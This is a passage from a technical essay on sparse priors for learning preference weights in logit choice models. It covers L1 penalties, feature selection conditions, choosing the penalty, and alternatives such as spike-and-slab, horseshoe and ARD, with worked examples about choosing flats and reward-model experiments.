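| 0.1 | 10,000 | 460 | 690 | 6,900 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 4,600 | 6,900 | 690,000 |

The fast rate gives an error bound only about 1.5 times the best possible one. The slow rate is a much weaker guarantee, since halving the error takes four times as many choices. Beyond about 14,500 choices, it is worse than the rate for plain maximum likelihood.

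### Where the logarithm comes from

There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to pick ten features out of 1,000. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so identifying one of these sets takes at least 78 choices, even from a perfectly consistent person. If noise makes every choice at most 73 percent predictable, each carries at most 0.16 bits, and the minimum rises to nearly 500.

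Yao and colleagues' lower bound refines this count. They construct very many weight lists that differ enough to matter but are too similar to distinguish reliably from n choices, so any method must sometimes confuse them. When features are correlated, their construction rotates the lists, which generally fills in the zeros, so the lists are no longer sparse. The proof is therefore convincing only for uncorrelated features.

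For the L1 penalty, the logarithm arises because each additional feature is another chance for a coincidence to look like a preference. Suppose a person chooses between 400 pairs of flats by tossing a coin, and only one flat in each pair has a certain feature. The number of chosen flats with the feature, minus the 200 expected by chance, has a standard deviation of 10. To exclude this feature 95 percent of the time, λ has to be about 20. To exclude all of 1,000 such features equally reliably, λ has to be about 41, and for a million features it only has to be about 55. In general, with n choices and d features, λ has to grow roughly in proportion to √(n·log d).

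The estimate minimises the penalised objective, so the objective is no higher there than at the true weights. Once λ exceeds the noise in every surplus, rearranging this inequality gives the slow rate, in which the error is at most a constant times λ/n times the sum of the absolute true weights. This doesn't require exact sparsity, so the bound is also small for a person with many tiny weights, as long as their absolute values have a small sum.

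If λ is at least twice as large as that noise, the same comparison shows that the total absolute error on the irrelevant features is at most three times that on the relevant ones. The *restricted eigenvalue condition* requires that, for any weight error v of this shape, the resulting mean squared error in the utility differences is at least half the squared length of v. The error then falls as the square of the slow rate. Yao and colleagues' proof also assumes a stricter condition, that all correlations are below 1/(32k), but uses it only to limit the size of each feature, which standardising does anyway.

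If the features are standardised, any two with a correlation above 0.5 break the condition, because raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount changes the utilities too little. Replacing "half" with a smaller fraction would allow higher correlations but make the constant larger.

The constant in the fast rate is about 6,800 with the values that Yao and colleagues give for options at most 1 apart, and the guaranteed error for 1,000 features falls below 1 only after more than half a million choices. Even this is optimistic, because the restricted eigenvalue condition implies that with 1,000 features some pairs of options are at least 22 apart. At that distance the proof has to allow for choices so one-sided that they carry almost no information, and the constant exceeds 10²². A sharper proof would use the curvature of the likelihood only near the true weights, as Li and Xu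 do for the estimate without a penalty. The rates are a useful guide to what happens when d or k doubles, but not to how many choices a survey needs.

### Tests on simulated choices and reward models

Yao and colleagues first simulated choices with 100 independent features and weights of total length 1, repeating each setting 20 times. The L1 penalty's advantage over maximum likelihood was larger when fewer weights were non-zero and when there were fewer choices. They set the penalty partly by a search that used the true weights, which a real analyst doesn't have.

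They then trained reward models on human comparisons of two answers. When they fine-tuned the whole language model on the rm-static data set, an L1 penalty on the last layer raised test accuracy by 0.9 percentage points for both Pythia-70M and Llama-3.2-1B, measured at the peak of a curve fitted through all the runs. In the best single setting, Llama-3.2-1B rose from 66.8 to 67.7 percent. They tried 13 penalties and compared the one with the highest test accuracy to a single baseline, so part of the gain is probably luck. But the penalised models also beat the baseline over a wide range of penalties, which luck from picking the best penalty wouldn't explain.

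The test with a *frozen backbone*, in which only the last layer learns, is closer to the theory because the features stay fixed. Llama-3.2-1B supplied 2,048 features, and the L1 penalty followed the formula λ = 0.5√n, without tuning. Accuracy rose by at least 3 percent over a baseline with no L1 penalty. At the smallest sample sizes, that baseline had more weights than comparisons, and almost any penalty helps in that situation. Yao and colleagues don't report a comparison with a tuned ridge penalty, which would show whether sparsity itself made the difference.

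The number of selected features is also hard to reconcile with a short fixed list. On rm-static, about 4.5 percent of the weights (roughly 92 features) were non-zero after 800 comparisons, and 7.5 percent (roughly 154) after 3,200. On SHP, a second data set with answers written by people, the share rose from 4.2 to 7.2 percent. If only a few dozen features mattered and the rest had weights of exactly zero, the count should level off once the method had found them.

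The growth in the number of selected features suggests a long tail of small weights, or many features that partly duplicate one another. A real effect produces a surplus that grows like n, while the noise in a surplus grows like √n, and so does λ in this experiment. Quadrupling the comparisons therefore halves the smallest effect that passes the threshold. More noise probably doesn't explain the growth, because an irrelevant feature's chance of being selected stays about the same.

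That reading depends on how they counted zeros, which neither the paper nor its appendix explains. In *SparsePreferenceLearning*, the guide to running their code, Yao, He and Gastpar name the script for this experiment but give no cut-off for counting a weight as zero. If they used Adam here as well, hardly any weight would be exactly zero, and the share would depend on the cut-off. Four times as many comparisons would also mean four times as many training steps in a single pass, which could push more weights over a fixed cut-off even if people's preferences didn't require it.

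### Predicting choices, estimating weights and finding the support

None of these rates guarantees finding the right features. The slow rate applies only to the utility differences between options, which are what matter for predicting choices. Yao and colleagues prove that, under the restricted eigenvalue condition, the estimated weights are also close to the true weights. But an estimate can be close to the true weights and still have the wrong support, for instance if it gives 50 irrelevant features a weight of 0.01 each.

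Prediction is the easiest goal, especially when it only requires ranking two options correctly, because an error in the estimated gap between their rewards reverses the order only if it is larger than the true gap. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses this to bound how often a learned reward ranks pairs correctly. If the mean squared error is 0.04, the estimated gap can be off by 1 or more for at most 4 percent of pairs, so nearly all pairs with a true gap of at least 1 are ranked correctly. This may be enough for a developer who wants a reward model to pick the better answer, but identifying which features people care about requires much more.

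### When an irrelevant feature gets in

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition under which the L1 penalty can recover the set of relevant features in linear regression. This *irrepresentable condition* concerns the least-squares coefficients for predicting each irrelevant feature from the relevant ones. When each coefficient is multiplied by the sign of that relevant feature's true weight, the sum of the results must lie strictly between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. Apart from a technicality about sums that approach 1, the condition is necessary and sufficient when the number of features is fixed and the amount of data grows. Liu and colleagues' result for rankings, described earlier, requires a version of the condition that holds for all combinations of signs.

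Suppose a person cares about light and quiet, with a weight of 1 on each, and doesn't care about the floor. Light and quiet are uncorrelated, but higher flats tend to be both brighter and quieter, so that

floor = 0.6 · light + 0.6 · quiet + something unrelated,

with all three features standardised. The sum is 1.2, so the condition fails. If the feature differences are normally distributed and the person makes 1,000 choices at exactly the rates the logit model implies, the L1 estimate depends on λ as follows:

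- Above 218, every weight is zero.
- Between 127 and 218, only the floor has a non-zero weight.
- Below 127, all three do. At λ = 50, light and quiet get about 0.51 each and the floor gets 0.17.

So every λ that selects any feature selects the floor, and the largest of these select only the floor. The floor enters first because it combines light and quiet, both of which the person likes, and so predicts the choices better than any other single feature. Light and quiet enter as λ decreases, but the penalty shrinks their weights. A little weight on the floor makes up for the shrinkage in both, and adds less to the penalty than raising the two weights separately would.

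A million choices would give the same pattern at values of λ a thousand times larger. As λ/n approaches zero, the floor's weight does too. The predictions and weights therefore become accurate, but the support stays wrong.

If the person liked light but preferred a lively street to a quiet one, the signs would differ, the sum would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, and the method would leave out the floor. So whether the method works depends on the tastes the analyst is trying to discover. Zhao and Yu also show that the condition holds when every pair of features has the same positive correlation below 1. But the sum can still be close to the limit of 1. With ten relevant features and correlations of 0.5, it is 0.91 if all ten weights are positive.

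### Small weights need many choices

The irrepresentable condition keeps irrelevant features out. Relevant features must have weights large enough to distinguish from noise in order to be selected. In Zhao and Yu's version of this *minimum-signal condition*, the smallest relevant weight may shrink as the sample size n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n.

The table shows approximately how many choices a simple survey needs for a 95 percent chance of finding the one feature that affects people's choices. In every pair of flats, each feature is randomly assigned to one flat and absent from the other. λ is just large enough to exclude every irrelevant feature about 95 percent of the time.

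| True weight | 1 candidate feature | 1,000 candidates | 1,000,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 140 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 580 | 1,460 | 2,260 |
| 0.1 | 5,200 | 13,000 | 20,200 |

The number of choices needed rises by a little over half when the candidate features increase from a thousand to a million, but about ninetyfold when the weight to be detected falls from 1 to 0.1. An analyst with 1,000 choices could reasonably claim to have found the strong preferences in such a survey, but not to have shown that the remaining features don't matter.

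### Choosing λ

Theory shows how λ should scale, but its actual value has to be chosen another way. For 1,000 choices and 1,000 yes-or-no features of the kind in the table, Yao and colleagues' theorem for the fast rate, with their constants for small utilities, gives a λ of about 300. A feature would then need to be on the chosen side in 80 percent of the pairs to get any weight. The calculation behind the table gives 64. The formula from their frozen-backbone experiment gives 16, which is about one standard deviation of the noise, so nearly a third of irrelevant features would get some weight. All three values grow like √n, and the best λ in their simulations followed this scaling closely.

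Most analysts choose λ by *cross-validation*. They split the choices into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine, and compute the log-likelihood of the tenth. They repeat this for each part and each λ, then keep the λ with the highest total. If the data contain several choices by the same person, those should stay in one part, because otherwise the model can score better by fitting that person's particular tastes.

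Cross-validation chooses the λ that gives the best predictions, and this tends to keep too many features. Suppose that ten of 1,000 uncorrelated features have large weights and that each weight's estimate, before soft-thresholding, has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The threshold that minimises the expected squared error is about 1.95, and it keeps about 50 of the 990 irrelevant features. A threshold of 4.06 would usually exclude them all, but it would shrink the ten real weights by 4.06 each and nearly triple the squared error. Zhao and Yu cite a proof by Leng and colleagues that, with uncorrelated features, the best λ for estimating the weights doesn't reliably select the right features. A common adjustment is to take the largest λ whose score is within one standard error of the best. Refitting without the penalty before scoring also helps, because a large λ then no longer distorts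 the predictions.

*Stability selection*, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, asks less of any single λ. The analyst draws a random half of the choices, fits the L1 model, notes which features it selects, and repeats this perhaps 100 times. Only features that appear in at least a share π of the halves, such as 0.9, make the final list. If each half selects q features on average, the expected number of irrelevant features on the list is at most

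q² / ((2π − 1) · d).

With 1,000 features, q = 20 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.5. In Yao and colleagues' experiment, 800 comparisons selected about 92 of 2,048 features. If random halves of 1,600 comparisons each selected about as many, the bound would be about 5, and the stable features would be far more credible than the list as a whole.

The bound assumes that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected and that the method does no worse than guessing. The floor in the example above breaks the first assumption. The L1 penalty selects it in nearly every half of the data, so it would look like one of the most stable features. Near-duplicates cause the opposite error. If some fits select one feature and the rest select its near-duplicate, each may appear in only half of the fits, and neither reaches 0.9 even though the person cares about what they share.

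### Confidence intervals after selection

The usual 95 percent confidence intervals can be badly wrong when the analyst uses the same choices to select features and then to refit the model. These intervals assume that the analyst selected the features before seeing the choices.

In the balcony example with 20 choices and λ = 4, a person who doesn't care about balconies still gets a non-zero weight about 4 percent of the time. With 15 balconies, the smallest number that passes the threshold, the standard interval around the refitted weight of 1.10 runs from 0.09 to 2.11, which excludes the true value of zero. More extreme counts give intervals further from zero. The intervals for irrelevant features that pass therefore essentially never contain the true value, instead of containing it 95 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 irrelevant features, about 41 would pass, and all of those would look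 statistically significant.

The simplest fix, as with refitted weights, is to select features using half of the choices and compute the intervals from the other half. This is valid, but it leaves fewer choices for each step, and a different split may lead to a different list of features.

*Selective inference* uses all the choices and measures how surprising the result is, given that the feature passed. In the example, 15 balconies is the least extreme count that could have passed on that side, so it provides no evidence against a weight of zero. The resulting intervals are valid but often very wide.

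The *debiased lasso* adds back an estimate of the shrinkage to every weight and gives an interval for each of the d features, without first selecting a subset. The theory requires k·log d to be small compared with √n. For d = 1,000 and k = 10, k·log d is 69, so n has to be well above 4,800. I expect few preference surveys of a single person to get near that.

### Asking better questions

An analyst who writes the questions can reduce the number of choices needed by varying many features at once. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the fact that options usually differ in many ways as a fundamental problem for inferring what drove a choice, but over many choices it is also an advantage. Suppose ten of 1,000 yes-or-no features have a weight of 1. Testing the features one at a time, with the same protection against false positives as before, takes about 140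 choices per feature, or 140,000 for all of them. If every feature varies at random in every pair, each choice gives a little information about all of them, and about 650 choices give each relevant feature a 95 percent chance of being found. However, a person can't realistically read a list of 1,000 differences, and someone who skims it will respond to only some of them.

The size of the differences matters too. If someone's weight is −1 per €100 of rent, the most informative pair for estimating that weight differs only in rent, by €240. It is 2.2 times as informative as a €100 difference and five times as informative as a €600 difference, where the choice is almost certain. But choosing €240 requires a rough idea of the weight, which is why it helps to adapt questions to earlier answers.

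If people never made errors, adaptive questions would be very efficient. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) makes this assumption and picks each question to shrink the set of weights that fit all the answers so far. Even so, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) proves that getting within ε of a person's utility takes at least on the order of d·log(1/ε) questions when the weights needn't be sparse. With logit noise, adaptive questions can't match that dependence on ε, because each answer carries limited information however well the analyst chooses the question. The squared error after n answers therefore can't fall faster than 1/n. Good questions lower the constant in that rate, which may still halve the length of a survey.

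The saving can be larger if the person only wants a recommendation. In *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026) re-rank the options after every answer, then pair the leader with the highest-ranked option it hasn't yet been paired with. They stop when the leader is probably within 5 percent of the best. In simulations, this stopping rule saved 11 to 36 percent of the comparisons after the opening set. People using their method say how many times better one option is than another, which is more informative than a plain choice, so the savings may not carry over to the logit model.

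*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a way to aim questions at the features a robot is still unsure about. The robot first watches a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop, and works out which features the demonstrations taught well and which they left unclear. A language model estimates which features are irrelevant. The robot then builds a Gaussian prior over the feature weights that is narrow for the well-taught features, flat for the unclear ones and concentrated near zero for the irrelevant ones. It asks the person to compare two movements, chosen so that the answer should reduce its uncertainty most. In simulations with four relevant and four irrelevant features, this method did up to 30.8 percent better than standard adaptive questioning when there were few questions.

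The prior here acts like a sparse prior, but the information about which weights are near zero comes from a language model, not from the person's choices. If the language model wrongly treats a feature as irrelevant, the robot is unlikely to ask about it, and the mistake may go uncorrected. Merker and colleagues also tell people which features to focus on, which further improved the learned rewards in their user study. These instructions make sense for teaching a robot, but they would bias a study of which features people use on their own, because they change what people pay attention to.

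## Do other sparsity priors work better than the Laplace?

Other priors usually predict choices only slightly better than the Laplace prior. Several of them are clearly better at estimating the weights and identifying which are nonzero, if there are enough choices. When some set of weights predicts every observed choice, the L1 penalty is among the safest options.

### One scale for two jobs

The Laplace prior gives every weight the same scale, so a λ large enough to set the irrelevant weights to zero also shrinks the large ones. In the balcony example, λ = 4 cuts the balcony weight from 2.20 to 0.85 for a person who took the balcony 18 times out of 20.

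*Adaptive Bayesian Predictive Inference for Sparse High-dimensional Regression* (Ročková, 2023) proves that this conflict also harms predictions that average over the whole posterior. The proof covers the simple case in which each weight has one noisy measurement. λ has to grow at least as fast as (d − k)/(k·log(d/k)) to stop the irrelevant weights from adding noise, but no faster than √log(d/k) to avoid shrinking the relevant ones too much. With k = 10 relevant weights out of d = 1,000 and every constant set to 1, λ would have to be at least about 21 and at most about 2.

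The Laplace prior's advantages are mostly practical. The objective is convex, only one setting needs tuning, and solvers are fast. *Lasso Meets Horseshoe* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2017) lists speed and convexity as the lasso's main advantages over its Bayesian rivals. Most of the alternatives below lack at least one of these advantages.

### Rivals that stay convex

The *adaptive lasso*, which Hui Zou proposed in 2006, fits the model twice. The first fit gives rough weights θ̂, and the second uses the penalty

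λ · Σⱼ |θⱼ|/|θ̂ⱼ|.

A feature with a large first estimate therefore gets a small penalty. For the person with 18 balcony choices, the first estimate is 2.20, so the effective λ is 4/2.20 = 1.82 and the final weight is 1.44 instead of 0.85. For the person with 13, the first estimate is 0.62 and the effective λ is 6.5, so the weight stays at zero.

This can also fix the selection of the irrelevant floor, which the L1 penalty selected because higher flats were both brighter and quieter. Suppose the first fit gives light and quiet weights near 1 and the floor a weight of 0.1. The second fit then penalises the floor ten times as heavily as light or quiet, so substituting the floor for them no longer lowers the total penalty. However, mistakes in the first fit carry over to the second. If someone chooses the flat with a balcony 20 times out of 20, the unpenalised first estimate of the balcony weight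 is infinite and its penalty in the second fit is zero, so analysts often use a ridge fit for the first step.

The *elastic net* adds a squared penalty to the L1 penalty:

λ · Σⱼ [ a|θⱼ| + (1 − a)θⱼ²/2 ],

where a is a number between 0 and 1. It is meant for correlated features. As noted earlier, it gives exact duplicates equal weights, because an even split makes the sum of squares smallest. With features that are merely similar, the elastic net tends to keep both instead of picking one almost arbitrarily. The result is more stable but less sparse, and the squared part shrinks large weights even more, so this is no answer to the complaint about a single scale. It also has a second setting to tune.

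The *group lasso* keeps or drops a set of weights together. For a categorical feature such as district, with p weights in the group, the penalty is

λ · √p · √(θ₁² + … + θ_p²).

A group's weights are all zero when its combined size, the square root of its summed squared surpluses, is at most λ√p. This prevents noise alone from producing a model in which the south matters and the east doesn't. Whether it also avoids the problem with reference categories depends on the coding. The person in the earlier example chose a central flat over a northern, a southern and an eastern one 13 times out of 20 each. With λ = 4 and the north as the reference, the surpluses are 9, −3 and −3, and their combined size of 9.9 is above the threshold of 6.9, so district stays in the model. With the centre as the reference, the surpluses are −3, −3 and −3, their combined size is 5.2, and district drops out. Giving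 all four districts a weight removes the arbitrary choice of reference. The combined size is then 10.4 and the threshold 8, so district stays in.

### Limiting the number of features directly

The most literal way to ask for few features is to charge a fixed price c for each one, whatever its weight:

−ℓ(θ) + c · (number of non-zero weights).

Statisticians call this the *L0 penalty*, and *best subset selection* is the version with a cap on the number of features. A feature is kept if it raises the log-likelihood by more than c, and its weight isn't shrunk. With c = 2, the person with 14 balcony choices gets a weight of 0, because the balcony raises the log-likelihood by only 1.65. With 15, the gain is 2.62 and the weight jumps to 1.10. In the floor example, a cap of two features selects light and quiet once there are enough choices, since no other pair fits as well.

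Best subset selection can take a lot of computation because it is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. *Distribution-dependent Generalization Bounds for Tuning Linear Regression Across Tasks* (2025) cites recent branch-and-bound solvers, which can rule out many subsets without fitting each one. Other programs search locally by adding, removing or swapping features, but they may miss the best subset.

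In linear regression, these methods often predict about as well as the lasso with far fewer features. *Lass-0* (2015) compares a local search with the lasso on nine real data sets. On one with 41 features, the lasso kept 24 on average and the local search kept 7, with prediction errors of 42.2 and 42.5 respectively. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022) reports a larger advantage over the lasso. On simulated data with highly correlated features, its L0 methods ranked cases better and more accurately identified which features had nonzero true weights.

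These results may be too optimistic for human choices, which are often noisy. *Subset Selection with Shrinkage* (2017) finds that when noise is as strong as the signal in a linear regression, L0 selection predicts worse than either the lasso or ridge regression. L0 selection picks features partly by chance and then doesn't shrink their inflated weights. Adding a small L1 or squared penalty fixes most of this, but the model then keeps slightly more features.

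Other penalties fall between L0 and L1, such as λ·Σ|θⱼ|^a with a between 0 and 1. In simulated linear regressions, Feng and colleagues found that smaller values of a gave less biased estimates of the non-zero weights, but with more variance.

### Spike-and-slab priors

*Conjugate priors for Bayesian Variable Selection in exponential family Generalized Linear Models* (2026) divides Bayesian sparsity priors into two classes, those that decide explicitly whether each feature is in the model and those that only shrink. *Spike-and-slab* priors are of the explicit kind. Each weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − w, and otherwise comes from a wide distribution, the slab:

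θⱼ ~ (1 − w) · (exactly zero) + w · N(0, s²).

The balcony example is easy to work out if the slab is a standard logistic distribution instead of a normal one, because every probability of taking the balcony is equally likely in advance. The *Bayes factor* is how many times more probable the choices are under the slab than under a weight of zero. For m balcony choices in 20 pairs, it is 2²⁰/(21·C), where C is the number of ways to pick m of the 20 pairs. The Bayes factor is 0.64 for 13 balcony choices, 3.2 for 15 and 263 for 18. If w is one half, the probabilities that the balcony matters are 0.39, 0.76 and 0.996, respectively.

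The next table compares the resulting posterior means with other estimates.

| Balcony chosen, of 20 | No penalty | Laplace, λ = 4 | Adaptive lasso, λ = 4 | L0, c = 2 | Spike-and-slab mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 1.10 | 0.79 |
| 18 | 2.20 | 0.85 | 1.44 | 2.20 | 1.99 |
| 20 | infinite | 1.39 | infinite | infinite | 3.60 |

The spike-and-slab prior reduces the weight at 13 choices by nearly two thirds and the weight at 18 by only a tenth, something the Laplace prior can't do. The spike-and-slab posterior mean is never exactly zero, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which features to keep. Vannucci's *Discrete Spike-and-Slab Priors* gives a common rule, which is to keep every feature whose probability of being in the model is above one half.

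The result depends on both w and the slab's width. If the analyst expects ten relevant features out of 1,000, w is 0.01, and the probability that the balcony matters falls to 0.03 for 15 choices and 0.73 for 18. Less obviously, a very wide slab weakens the evidence for a feature, because it puts most of its probability on enormous weights that fit the choices badly. If the slab is normal with a standard deviation of 10, the Bayes factor for 15 choices drops from 3.2 to about 0.7, which is evidence against the balcony mattering.

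The posterior covers 2^d possible supports, so for more than about 25 or 30 features a program has to sample them. Vannucci describes the usual sampler. At each step it proposes to add a feature, delete one or swap two, and it accepts the proposal with a probability that depends on how much better the new model is. In linear regression the weights can be integrated out analytically, but in a logit model they can't, so the program has to sample them too. It can do this by adding random variables from the *Pólya–Gamma* distribution. Conditional on these variables, the weights are normally distributed.

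A compromise is the *spike-and-slab lasso* of Ročková and Edward George, which uses a narrow Laplace distribution as the spike and a wide one as the slab. The strength of the penalty's pull toward zero then depends on the weight's size. With λ = 10 for the spike, λ = 0.5 for the slab and equal odds between them, the pull is 9.5 at a weight of zero, 1.9 at 0.5 and 0.5 at 1. An optimiser can find exact zeros without sampling, but the objective may have several local minima. Ročková also proves that mixing two Laplace distributions corrects the poor predictions that a single one produces. A version that learns the share of relevant features from the data does about as well as one that is given it.

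### The horseshoe

The *horseshoe* prior only shrinks. It gives each weight a normal distribution with a scale of its own:

θⱼ ~ N(0, s²rⱼ²), with rⱼ and s drawn from half-Cauchy distributions.

The shared scale s shrinks all the weights towards zero, while the individual scales rⱼ allow some to stay large, because the half-Cauchy distribution often produces very large values. If a weight has one measurement with a noise variance of 1, and s is 1, its posterior mean for a given rⱼ is the measurement times 1 − κ, where κ = 1/(1 + rⱼ²). Before any data are seen, κ is below 0.1 a fifth of the time and above 0.9 another fifth, so the prior favours leaving a weight nearly unchanged or shrinking it almost to zero. The prior is called the horseshoe because the graph of κ's density is U-shaped.

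In linear models with very many weights, the full horseshoe posterior concentrates near the true weights at almost the best possible rate, according to *Bayesian inference in high-dimensional models* (2021). As described earlier, the full Laplace posterior doesn't. The horseshoe is also easier to sample from than a spike-and-slab prior, because the sampler doesn't have to decide which weights to include. But it can't replace the Laplace prior in a MAP estimate, because its density is infinite at zero, which puts the highest point of the posterior there regardless of the person's choices. Analysts use the posterior mean or median instead, and need a cut-off to select features.

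Separation, where a feature perfectly predicts the choices, also causes trouble for the horseshoe. If the person takes the balcony 20 times out of 20, the likelihood levels off at 1 as the weight grows, while the prior falls only like 1/θ², so the posterior mean is infinite. The *regularised horseshoe* limits how far large weights can escape shrinkage, and *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) recommends it when the data provide only weak evidence. *Estimating Discrete Choice Demand Models with Sparse Market-Product Shocks* (2025) uses the ordinary horseshoe in a model of consumer choice, but applies it to unexplained jumps in demand for a product in one market rather than to preference weights.

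### A learned variance for every feature

*Automatic relevance determination* (ARD) also gives each weight its own normal prior, θⱼ ~ N(0, vⱼ), but it estimates the variances vⱼ instead of averaging over them. It picks the variances that make the observed choices most probable after integrating over all possible weights. If the best variance for a weight is zero, that weight is fixed at zero and its feature is removed from the model.

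Suppose again that y is a measurement of one weight, with a noise variance of 1. If the weight's prior variance is v, then y has variance 1 + v, and the most probable v is y² − 1, or zero if y is between −1 and 1. Outside that range, the estimate of the weight is y − 1/y, so a measurement of 1.5 shrinks to 0.83 and one of 5 only to 4.8. Large weights are nearly unchanged, and there is no λ to tune. But an irrelevant feature has a measurement outside −1 to 1 about a third of the time, so ARD leaves many irrelevant features with small, non-zero variances. The analyst still has to decide which variances are small enough to ignore.

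Rodrigues, Ortelli and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Automatic Relevance Determination for Utility Function Specification in Discrete Choice Models*, brought ARD to the logit model. All the weights that describe one categorical variable share a prior variance, so the model keeps or drops the variable as a whole. The integral over the weights has no exact formula, so they used *variational inference*, which approximates the posterior with the closest distribution of a simpler kind. Here, that distribution is an independent normal for each weight, with mean μ and variance c². For any μ and c, the best prior variance for a variable is the average of μ² + c² over its weights. The program improves μ and c in small steps, each using one random draw of the weights and a small batch of choices. It may stop at a local optimum.

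Rodrigues and colleagues used data from a survey of rail passengers in Switzerland about the Swissmetro, a proposed underground high-speed railway. The survey collected 10,692 responses from 1,188 people, who chose between the train, the Swissmetro and, if they owned one, a car. To test whether ARD finds the right features, the researchers wrote down nine sets of utility functions, fitted each to the real choices, then simulated new choices from each fitted model. They therefore knew the true support, while the trips and travellers were still real.

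The program had to find the true terms among 252 candidates, which included travel time, cost and the interval between departures, their logarithms, and interactions with the traveller's age, trip purpose and season ticket. A larger set of 602 added more transformations and interactions. The nine sets contained about 90 true terms in total, and the program made four mistakes:

- It dropped the cost of driving in a model where that cost also interacted with nine trip purposes. The interactions could absorb the effect.
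- It gave the interval between Swissmetro departures a variance of only 0.001, below the 0.002 for an irrelevant cost term. No cut-off could have kept one and excluded the other.
- It missed an interaction between driving cost and luggage, which Rodrigues and colleagues couldn't explain.
- It chose the logarithm of train travel time instead of a fitted power transformation (a Box–Cox transform). The two had a correlation of 0.998.

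In a further test, they added random noise variables until there were 3,000 candidates, and the program still recovered the true terms. Pure noise is a relatively easy test because it doesn't resemble the relevant features, and such resemblance is the usual reason selection methods choose the wrong ones. On a laptop, the runs took about ten minutes for 252 candidates, an hour for 602 and five hours for 3,000.

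Rodrigues and colleagues call the two travel-time transformations equivalent, but in that test the log-likelihood on held-out choices was 124 lower than with the true terms. In the tests with 252 candidates, it was 1 to 3 lower. The swap may not explain the whole gap, because the log-likelihood was also 66 lower in another test with 602 candidates, even though the program had found every term. The approximate inference may also have reduced the log-likelihood.

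Rodrigues and colleagues compared ARD with a logit model that used every candidate and no penalty. ARD did better in all the tests. In one, it correctly predicted 65.3 percent of held-out choices, compared with 61.4 percent for the unpenalized model. Almost any penalty would help there, and the study didn't include an L1 penalty. The results are good evidence that giving each weight its own variance can identify the nonzero weights from realistic choice data, but they don't show that the Laplace prior would have done worse.

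On the real choices, Rodrigues and colleagues used ARD to rank the variables, then built seven models of increasing size from the ranking and fitted each without a penalty. The sixth predicted 67.7 percent of held-out choices, against 64.4 and 65.0 percent for two models that experts had specified. They appear to have ranked the variables using all the choices before setting some aside, which would inflate their models' accuracy. The ranking also had no clear cutoff. For the ordinary train, the variances declined gradually from 9.5 to 0.03 over the first twenty entries, whereas in the simulations they fell almost to zero after the true terms.

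For shopping trips, the cost weights added up to a positive number, which wrongly implies that higher fares made the train and the Swissmetro more attractive. Rodrigues and colleagues suspect that the model was missing a three-way interaction between cost, season ticket and purpose, which wasn't among the candidate features. A prior only affects the weights of features that are among the candidates, and none of the priors here rules out a preference for paying more unless the analyst adds that constraint.

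### How the priors compare in logistic models

The broadest recent comparison is *Comparing Variable Selection and Model Averaging Methods for Logistic Regression*, by Sekulovski, Bartoš and colleagues (2025). They fitted a logistic model to each of 11 real data sets from fields such as medicine and astronomy, simulated 100 new sets of yes-or-no outcomes from each model, and ran 28 methods on every simulated data set. Separation occurred in 42 percent of the simulated data sets and changed the ranking of the methods so much that they reported the results for those data sets separately.

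The table gives errors relative to a standard spike-and-slab prior, and lower is better. Prediction error is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. MCP is a penalty that grows like L1 for small weights but levels off for large ones.

| Method | Weights, no separation | Prediction, no separation | Weights, separation | Prediction, separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
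| Best g-prior | 0.80 | 0.97 | 33 | 0.98 |
| Spike-and-slab | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MCP | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| L1 | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Elastic net | 1.30 | 1.03 | 0.27 | 0.95 |
| Ridge | 1.48 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.06 |

A *g-prior* works like a spike-and-slab prior whose slab is wider in directions where the data provide little information. Without separation, the best g-prior had an error in the weights about a third lower than L1's, but its prediction error was only 5 percent lower. The first difference matters to an analyst estimating what a balcony is worth in rent, but one who only wants to forecast choices could ignore both. With separation, the data provide almost no information about some directions, so the slab becomes extremely wide and the weights become huge. In that case, the L1 penalty had the smallest error in the weights of all 28 methods.

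L1 was also much faster, averaging half a minute with separation, compared with 56 minutes for the spike-and-slab prior. Sekulovski and colleagues caution, however, that such times depend heavily on the software.

They couldn't score the L1 penalty on selection, because their measure needs a probability that each feature is relevant. *Automated Bayesian variable selection methods for binary regression models* (Bergrab and Aßmann, 2024) does compare selected features, though on data with missing values and with a model that has normal instead of logistic noise. The lasso, ridge regression, the elastic net and a spike-and-slab prior all selected well in simple simulations, but the spike-and-slab prior was the most reliable in more complex ones. Together with the L0 results, this suggests that the choice of prior matters most for which features are selected, a good deal for the sizes of the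 weights, and little for predictions. None of these studies tests the horseshoe, ARD and the adaptive lasso against L1 on human choices, so any ranking of those three for preference weights is a guess.

### Priors centred away from zero

All the priors so far treat zero as the best first guess for a weight. For rent this is odd, since hardly anybody prefers to pay more. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2021), in *Robust Priors for Regularized Regression*, make the same objection and shrink the weights towards the solution of a simple decision rule instead. The penalty is

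(λ/2) · Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ⁰ⱼ)²,

where θ⁰ holds the rule's weights. They take these from one of two rules. *Tallying* counts the features in favour of each option, so its weights differ in sign but not in size. *Take-the-best* decides on the most predictive feature that differs between the options. They represent it by weights that double with each rank, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so that no combination of lower-ranked features can outvote a higher one. In both cases, the program first works out each feature's direction from the data, one feature at a time, and then fits one overall scale.

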